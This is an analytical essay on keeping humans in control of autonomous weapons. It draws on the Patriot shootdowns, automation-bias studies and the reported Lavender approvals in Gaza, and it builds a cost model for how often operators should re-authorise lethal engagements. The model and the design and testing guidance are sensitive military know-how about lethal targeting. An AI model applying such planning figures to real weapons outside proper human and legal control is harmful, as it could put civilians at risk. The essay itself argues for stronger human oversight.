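The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile and the rules allowed the crew to defend themselves, so they fired.

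The Tornado had not answered because its identification equipment was faulty, probably after a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query, which all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world and were broad enough to fit a descending jet.

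The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the shootdown, gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Neither source explains the difference, and the two figures may measure different parts of the event. The inquiry's figure seems more reliable because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. Hawley mentions the shorter time in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles, and the software had not classified the Tornado as a ballistic missile.

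If the crew did have a minute, they had more time than drivers need for any step in the table. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. More time would have helped this crew only if they had used it to keep watching or to ask someone who knew which aircraft were returning.

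### The system's mode and what changed afterwards

Patriot has two modes (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

The public summaries of the official inquiries do not state which mode the battery was using. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile and that the battery was operating "autonomously", which here means without a direct link to its headquarters. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, calls Patriot's operating protocol in that war "largely automatic". Hawley writes that a change made after the shootdown allowed batteries to "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests they were already using it.

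That change put the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone returned them to ready. Commanders wanted a second check before each engagement, which is a form of re-authorisation. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

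The officer had authorised an attack without intending to. A military can prevent this kind of mistake by using separate commands to prepare a weapon and to permit it to fire, and by showing the weapon's current mode to whoever gives the order.

The US Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that waiting for approval is often too slow against ballistic missiles, but no more arrived during that campaign. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017. The army also began teaching crews to question the software's classifications. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a controller after take-off.

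Hawley reports that even after these changes, crews continued to make similar mistakes in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American jet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine. Both crew members ejected safely.

### Consent compared with veto

Psychologists have run experiments on arrangements like Patriot's two modes. They call the semi-automatic kind consent and the automatic kind veto.

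In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper asked 12 people to supervise one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The participants worked under consent, under veto and with manual control. Some received advice that was always correct and others received advice that was wrong 5 per cent of the time, without being told which. Participants performed clearly better under consent than under veto or manual control. The effects of consent on workload and awareness were less consistent, and depended on the number of drones and the quality of the advice.

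This supports re-authorisation over supervision, but a simulator study of 12 people is weak evidence about how a crew would perform under attack. Re-authorisation also does little good if the operator approves everything. Hawley concludes from 35 years of work on the Patriot missile system that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode.

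### Deference to the machine's advice

Automation bias is psychologists' term for undue reliance on a machine's recommendation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in 1999, using a simulated flight task and a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without an aid. When accurate instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, participants followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

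In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn report the broadest test of automation bias in a security setting. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI. They varied the task's difficulty and whether they described the adviser as highly competent.

People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to trained operators. Still, they suggest that a brief introduction to AI could make operators trust it more without helping them spot its mistakes.

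An alarm deserves less trust when real targets are rare, as with the weapon that mistook school buses for armoured vehicles. The Defense Science Board notes that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during 30 days of the Iraq war, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile. It would identify 99.975 per cent of friendly flights correctly, yet raise about ten false alarms alongside nine real ones, so a crew that believed every alarm would be wrong more than half the time.

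The board concluded that Patriot's design suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. Operators can use that control well only if they know how rare real threats are.

### Attention during long, dull watches

Major General Michael Vane, who asked the army's psychologists to examine the Patriot shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

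Experiments since the 1940s have shown how quickly attention fades. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist studying why radar operators missed submarines, had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. The share of jumps they missed rose by about ten percentage points after the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two hours.

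Re-authorisation avoids part of this problem because the weapon alerts the operator, who doesn't have to notice a change unaided. The operator still needs time to understand the situation. Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research showing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness of the traffic. An operator who has watched empty countryside for an hour may need much longer to remember which villages are supposed to be empty and where friendly vehicles are. A request could shorten this time by showing the current picture alongside what has changed since the last decision.

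### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

An April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that human checks took about 20 seconds per target for Lavender, the Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The investigation was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he approved dozens of targets a day and added nothing as a human except a "stamp of approval". The officers said the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

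The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called the software a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how long a typical approval took. But the military's description of its rules does not show how carefully officers followed them under pressure.

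Lavender is not a weapon, and aircrews carried out the strikes later. The officers said that a man was sometimes no longer at home when the bombs fell, and that nobody had checked again. By their account, the approval was too hasty to test whether he was a lawful target, and he could then move before the attack. A longer first review would have helped confirm his identity, but only a later check could have established where he was.

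How long a person needs to approve an attack depends on how much they already know about the target. Twenty seconds can be enough for an operator who has followed a vehicle for an hour to check that it is still alone on the road, but it is too short to examine the intelligence on a stranger.

### The proposal for a five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The group argues that AI has sped up targeting in the war with Iran, and that it is unclear whether analysts can properly assess the software's recommendations.

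Commanders could waive the minimum if a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. The law would exempt defences that would fail if delayed. Jacqueline Viteznik's examples in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* include Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, and guns that shoot down artillery shells. The minimum would mainly cover less urgent attacks on people, vehicles and ships.

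ARI also wants developers to document a system's training data, known failures and unsuitable uses before receiving a contract. This could help an operator more than a few extra seconds would, because the operator could learn from it when to doubt the software.

Viteznik bases the number partly on the research on drivers. She writes that people cannot gain even minimal awareness in less than about three seconds, and that extra time brings diminishing returns after about seven. She sets an upper bound of ten seconds, citing research in which ten-second delays in position updates made it harder to tell friend from enemy. But those delays made the information older without giving anyone longer to think, so they are weak evidence for how long a decision should take.

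In a 2015 driving-simulator study by Mok and colleagues, few drivers given two seconds' warning got past a hazard safely, while those given five or eight seconds did considerably better.

However, five seconds looks too short for understanding a complicated scene. People needed 7 to 12 seconds to work out where a few cars were on a straight road, and eight to spot a hidden hazard. In another simulator experiment, 50 drivers played a computer game until the car asked them to take over. Those with four seconds' warning looked at 29 per cent of the hidden hazards, and those with six seconds looked at 47 per cent. An operator with five seconds might therefore miss more than half of such hazards. Lu and colleagues decline to recommend a general warning time because the time people need depends so much on how complex the traffic is.

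ARI uses the figure of less than ten seconds for the Tornado shootdown, and concedes that the case does not prove a five-second minimum would have prevented it. By the British inquiry's figure, the crew that fired had one minute, and the reported approvals in Gaza took 20 seconds. Both times exceed five seconds, so the proposed minimum would not have prevented either failure.

ARI presents five seconds as a minimum and accepts that operators also need training and well-designed displays. The minimum would still rule out approvals given in a second or two, and investigators could check compliance from a weapon's records. It would also make commanders justify removing the human decision, which may be the proposal's most useful effect.

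Congress would have to define the five seconds carefully. ARI's paper makes human approval the default, but Viteznik also describes the rule as five seconds that must pass between a recommendation and the engagement. A weapon that waited five seconds and then fired unless someone objected would fit that description, even though the operator could only veto the attack. The law should therefore forbid the weapon to fire unless the operator approves, and the five seconds should start when the operator can see the target and its surroundings.

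### When requests come too often

Operators who have plenty of time for each decision can still learn to approve requests without checking them. Suppose an operator receives 200 requests in a shift, two of which are wrong. Each takes 30 seconds to check properly, so checking them all takes an hour and 40 minutes. An operator who instead approves every request immediately will be right 99 per cent of the time and may never learn about the two mistakes.

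People also become worse at finding errors when errors are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated baggage images for tools. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only 1 per cent did, they missed 30 per cent because they had become used to finding nothing.

Frequent re-authorisation is less protective than it appears. An operator who has to renew an order every two minutes, when almost nothing ever changes, will probably start renewing it out of habit. Sending fewer requests helps if they concern real changes or doubts, because the operator has more time for each one and more reason to expect that some should be refused. The number of weapons per operator also matters, since each weapon adds its own requests.

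To keep operators alert, a military could mix test requests containing known errors with real ones, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto security staff's X-ray screens. The test would have to be unable to release a real weapon, and the operator would learn the result immediately. Too many tests would take time away from real decisions, and operators might learn to recognise them.

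In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) suggests making operators think before they can approve an attack. For example, the display could require them to confirm from another source that no civilians are near the target. This is harder to do by reflex than pressing a button, but an operator could still tick the box without checking. It would work better if operators had to record which source they used and when it last observed the area, because they would notice if the information was too old.

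## Setting the interval in design and operational planning

Frequent checks use up the operator's attention, while infrequent ones let the weapon attack based on outdated information. A simple model can show how to balance these two problems. All its numbers are invented, so it illustrates how the factors combine, but its output is not a recommended interval for any real weapon.

### A model of the interval

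Suppose the premises of an authorisation fail *λ* times an hour on average and stay failed until a person checks them, which happens every *T* hours. The weapon makes *μ* engagements an hour, and each engagement on failed premises does harm *H*. Each check imposes a burden *c*, which covers the operator's time and any delay to the mission.

Checking costs *c*/*T* an hour. A premise that fails between two checks stays failed for half the interval on average, so the authorisation is stale for about *λT*/2 of the time. The weapon therefore makes *λμT*/2 engagements an hour on failed premises, and the harm from these is *λμHT*/2. The total is:

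hourly cost = *c*/*T* + *λμHT*/2

As *T* grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Their total is lowest when the two are equal, at *T* = √(2*c*/*λμH*). The minimum total is √(2*cλμH*).

Suppose the weapon makes one engagement an hour (*μ* = 1), and an engagement on failed premises is 1,000 times as bad as a check (*H* = 1,000, *c* = 1). The premises fail twice an hour in a city and once every 100 hours at sea.

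| | City (*λ* = 2) | Sea (*λ* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 1.9 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Hourly cost at that interval | 63 | 4.5 |
| Best interval if each check costs four times as much | 3.8 minutes | 54 minutes |

Premises fail 200 times as often in the city, but the best interval is only 14 times shorter because of the square root.

The model also reflects the disagreement about large threats. Delays with worse consequences raise *c* and lengthen the best interval, while a more powerful warhead raises *H* and shortens it. If both *c* and *H* rise fourfold, the best interval does not change.

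For the loitering weapon in the earlier example, three premises failed in a two-hour mission with one engagement. With the same costs, the best interval for renewing the order is about three minutes, so half an hour would be far too long.

Planners will rarely know *λ* precisely, but moderate errors matter little. Underestimating *λ* fourfold makes the interval twice as long as the best one, which raises the hourly cost by only 25 per cent. Larger errors are easy to make in quiet places, though. If planners watch an area for 30 hours and nothing relevant changes, they can be 95 per cent confident only that *λ* is below about 0.1. To be equally confident that it is below 0.01, they would need about 300 uneventful hours. At 0.1 the best interval is 8.5 minutes, less than a third of the best interval at sea.

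### Asking before each engagement

The weapon could instead request a decision whenever it is about to strike. Suppose each request carries a loss of 10 rather than 1, because the operator has to drop other work and the target may escape in the meantime. At one engagement an hour, the loss is then 10 an hour everywhere. That is much less than the 63 under the best timed schedule in the city, but more than twice the 4.5 under the schedule at sea. The two arrangements produce equal losses when premises fail once every 20 hours.

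The operating environment can therefore change the form of re-authorisation as well as its frequency. Timed renewals make sense where little changes. If the facts behind an authorisation usually change before the next target appears, it makes more sense for the weapon to request authorisation before each strike.

This comparison assumes that the operator always notices a failed premise. In the city, premises will have failed before about two in three engagements, and the operator has only one check before each strike to notice. With a timed schedule, an operator who misses a change has another chance to notice it two minutes later.

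| Changes that each check misses | Hourly cost of asking before each engagement | Hourly cost of the best timed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 63 |
| 5 per cent | 44 | 66 |
| 10 per cent | 79 | 70 |

Combining timed checks with a request before each engagement works better than using either alone. If the operator misses 10 per cent of changes, a timed check every five and a half minutes plus a request before each engagement requires about 32 checks an hour. These figures treat every check as an independent chance to notice a change, which is realistic only if the two kinds of check draw on different information. For example, the timed check could use an aircraft watching the roads, and the check before an engagement could use the weapon's own camera.

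### What the model leaves out

Enemy commanders who know the weapon's schedule can move civilians or decoys into place just after a check, so that the authorisation stays stale for the whole interval instead of, on average, half of it. The best interval in the city then falls to 1.3 minutes, and the lowest hourly cost rises to 89. Varying the time between checks at random removes most of this advantage, unless the enemy can detect each check from its radio traffic.

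The model also puts civilian deaths and an operator's time on the same scale, which the law of war does not allow a commander to do freely. Attackers must not skip a feasible check just because a formula gives a longer interval. Planners should therefore first work out the longest interval that the law and their orders permit, then use the model only to shorten it.

No interval helps when a person has less time than they need to decide. If the weapon in the city made 40 engagements an hour, its best interval would be 18 seconds, which is too short for a decision that takes 30 seconds. The commander would have to slow the weapon down, add operators, or use it somewhere else. A ship's missile defence cannot be slowed down, so its crew has to rely on an automatic mode that expires.

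### When another look is worth its cost

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a method in 1970 for deciding how long the supervisor of an automated process should wait between checks. The supervisor resets the controls after each check. Before checking, the supervisor estimates how much the new information is likely to improve the settings and weighs that against the drawbacks of getting it.

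Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information. It is zero if the person would make the same decision whatever the information showed. For example, an operator who will approve every strike gains nothing from a more recent picture of the village.

The idea also gives a rule for a single engagement. If the loss from a request is 10 and the loss from a strike on failed premises is 1,000, the request is worth making once the chance that the premises have failed exceeds 1 per cent. The chance reaches that level 18 seconds after the last check in the city and an hour after it at sea. Designers could therefore set a weapon to request authorisation before a strike only when its last authorisation is older than a fixed limit.

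People do not choose these intervals well by instinct. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) asked participants to predict a randomly varying signal and penalised them for each sample and for the size of their errors. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when these were the best choice. This was a laboratory task with no lives at stake, and commanders under wartime pressure may instead choose intervals that are too long. But the result suggests that an operator who is free to choose may check a weapon over a quiet stretch of sea too often, leaving less attention for one over a city.

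### How many weapons one operator can serve

Robotics researchers study a similar question, which is how long a person can leave a robot alone. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define "neglect time" as the time before an unattended robot's performance drops below an acceptable level. Their example is a simple robot that travels in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock. The more obstacles there are, the sooner it needs help. Designers can lengthen its neglect time by slowing it down, but then it takes longer to reach its goal.

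The comparison with weapons has an important limit. A robot that hits a tree stops, so its operator can see that it needs attention. A loitering weapon flies and searches just as well after its authorisation has gone stale, so its operator gets no such sign.

Olsen and Goodrich estimate how many robots one person can handle, which they call fan-out, by adding the time a robot can be neglected to the time it needs attention, then dividing the total by the attention time. If each decision takes 30 seconds, an operator who renews authorisations on the model's best schedule can handle three weapons in the city or 53 at sea.

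With three weapons in the city, the operator is busy 79 per cent of the time, and with 53 at sea, 99 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Staying within that limit would allow the operator only two weapons in the city or 37 at sea.

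Cummings and Mitchell also point out that fan-out leaves out the time drones spend waiting, either because two need help at once or because the operator hasn't noticed that one needs it. In the simulation they used to test this, one person supervised four drones attacking air defences, changed the drones' plans when something unexpected happened, and gave the commands to arm and fire. Including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when the system was highly automated and needed the operator only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36 per cent. If the largest cut applied to the model's weapons, one operator could serve one in the city and 17 at sea.

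Averages can hide this problem. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person helping ten robots learn tasks such as handling a test tube would be busy only 8.5 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the task. But the paper warns that these averages put no limit on how many robots need help at the same moment or how long they wait. Weapons are especially likely to need fresh authorisation together, because one event, such as a column of refugees on the main road, can undermine several authorisations at once.

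A military can raise fan-out by giving one command to a whole group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes software for controlling an offensive swarm, reports that one operator could command eight to twelve robots at once in earlier work, and that giving a single command to several robots reduces the time spent on each. For re-authorisation, this time saving is safe only if the authorisation rests on the same premises for every robot. An operator who looks once at an open road can authorise six weapons to attack the same column, but would have to check each location separately if the weapons were attacking in six different villages.

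A longer best interval does not always let one operator handle more weapons. If *c* rises fourfold because each decision takes two minutes instead of 30 seconds, the best interval only doubles. Each weapon then takes up twice as much of the operator's time, so the operator can handle half as many.

### Measuring the operator's influence

An operator with enough time may still have little effect on what the weapon attacks. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures this effect as the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once everything the automation has reported is known. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certainty. The share runs from 0, when the automation fully determines the outcome, to 1, when the outcome is independent of the automation.

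Suppose the software labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator follows its advice 90 per cent of the time, whether the advice is to attack or not. The uncertainty about whether the weapon attacks a given object is one bit, and 0.47 bits remain once the software's label is known, so the operator's share is 47 per cent. If the operator follows the advice 99 per cent of the time, the share drops to 8 per cent.

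Douer and Meyer apply the measure to an autonomous weapon with a perfectly rational operator. The operator and the software use different information to try to tell targets from similar-looking objects. The operator's share falls below 20 per cent if the software is more than twice as good at this as the operator, and is close to zero if the software is more than three times as good. A rational operator defers to such software, so a rule that a human must approve each attack would change very few outcomes. The share rises to between 40 and 50 per cent if the operator and the designers disagree strongly about how bad different mistakes are.

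This is a useful warning against counting approvals, but the measure captures only the operator's influence, not the quality of the operator's decisions. An operator who tossed a coin and ignored the software would score 1. The measure also leaves out time, so a weapon that waits for approval and one that only allows a veto can score the same. Douer and Meyer acknowledge this limitation.

The measure also assumes that conditions stay the same, but re-authorisation exists because they change. Software that is three times as good as a person at recognising tanks may have no information about a ceasefire. Designers can use the measure to identify requests to which the operator contributes almost nothing. They can then give the operator information that the software lacks, or remove those requests so that the operator has more time for others.

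### What designers should fix

According to CNAS (2025), no part of the organisations that buy and operate autonomous systems can make them safe and effective on its own. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that when a system acts without human control, responsibility for its safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. A commander can choose a two-minute interval only if developers have built a weapon that can keep to it.

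Designers should set a maximum interval between authorisations and a maximum number of engagements per authorisation, which planners can lower but nobody in the field can raise. Enforcing these limits requires a clock and a counter that the targeting software cannot alter.

The interval should start when someone last observed the facts, because they begin to go out of date then. If it started when the operator approved the strike, the operator could rely on a ten-minute-old picture and still receive a full new interval. In the model's city, a picture more than two minutes old would be too old to support any approval.

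If a request for fresh authorisation goes unanswered, the weapon should lose permission to strike, in keeping with the American clause on time and area. Designers have to calculate the last moment a diving weapon can turn away, and require a valid authorisation at that point.

A weapon has to request fresh authorisation early enough for the operator to answer before the current authorisation expires. If an operator serves two weapons in the city and each decision takes 30 seconds, a request may have to wait while the operator decides on the other weapon's request. The weapon should therefore send its request one minute before expiry, which is just before the midpoint of the 1.9-minute interval.

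### What planners should set for each mission

Planners know the place and the enemy, so they should set the actual interval, up to the designers' maximum. They can start by listing the premises the authorisation rests on and estimating how often each one stops being true.

Each premise can have its own interval, because some are much easier to check than others. Suppose that, in the loitering example, the villages and the friendly vehicles each change once every two hours, with one engagement an hour and the same harm as before. If checking the villages has a burden of 1, because a person has to study a camera picture, the best interval is 3.8 minutes. If the vehicles report their positions automatically, checking them might have a burden of 0.1, and the best interval is 1.2 minutes. Software can check the vehicles, suspend permission when one crosses the river, and leave the operator to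 decide what to do next.

Planners should also choose timed renewals, requests before each engagement, or both, and decide how many weapons each operator will handle. They can record these choices and the reasons for them in the order or in an advance directive. If too few operators are available, planners should launch fewer weapons rather than lengthen the interval, because a staff shortage does not affect how quickly the villages change.

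### Who may extend an interval

Anyone supervising the weapon should be able to shorten an interval or stop the mission. Extending an interval is riskier, because the person who wants more time is often the one under the most pressure to finish the attack. The commander who set the interval, or someone with equal authority, should have to approve any extension after seeing current information about the premises. The system should record who approved it and what information they had seen.

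Sending every extension to a senior headquarters would also cause problems, and Deveraux warns against keeping the authority to release autonomous weapons at unnecessarily high levels. In the model, if a decision at a higher headquarters costs four times as much as one by the local commander, the best interval doubles and so does the lowest hourly cost, from 63 to 126 in the city. The senior officer would have to catch many more mistakes to justify that, and one who can see less of the target area than the local commander probably would not.

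### What testers should record

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how American forces test autonomous systems in realistic conditions. It requires much of the evidence needed to test how long an authorisation stays sound, but it does not include such a test.

| What the interval depends on | What testers could record | What the manual already requires |
|---|---|---|
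| How often premises fail | Changes per hour in realistic exercises, and the delay before anyone notices | A plan to monitor changes in the environment, and timely detection of drift in the data |
| What each check costs | Time from request to decision, and targets lost while waiting | The system's response time and the amount of work it can handle |
| How many failures people miss | The share of deliberately planted changes that operators catch | The user's ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour |
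| Whether the limits hold | The time at which permission actually ends, including under jamming | Exploration of degraded and failure states |

The biggest gap is in measuring how much time and work checks require. The manual's measures of response time and workload describe the machine, but a weapon that responds to a command in a tenth of a second may still depend on an operator who needs a minute to give one. The manual also calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, so testers could time operators' decisions during the same trials. They would have to devise some of the measures themselves, because the guidebook describes the department's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

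Testers should vary the number of weapons per operator until performance drops, and include moments when several weapons request authorisation at once. They should also leave some requests unanswered to confirm that the weapon stops. In a proposal published by Modern War Institute, Oktenli suggests plotting a weapon's permission state throughout a test. This plot would show any strike made after an authorisation had expired.

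Tests before fielding cannot set the interval permanently. The manual requires programme managers to set criteria for when a weapon already in service must be retested, and a change in operators' decision times would be a sensible criterion to add. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Planners would therefore have weaker evidence about the behaviour of a weapon that relies on either, which is a reason to give it a shorter interval.

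Results from the field should also go back to the planners. If crews need 90 seconds for each decision instead of the 30 that planners assumed, an operator on the model's city schedule can serve only one weapon, which takes up 79 per cent of the operator's time.
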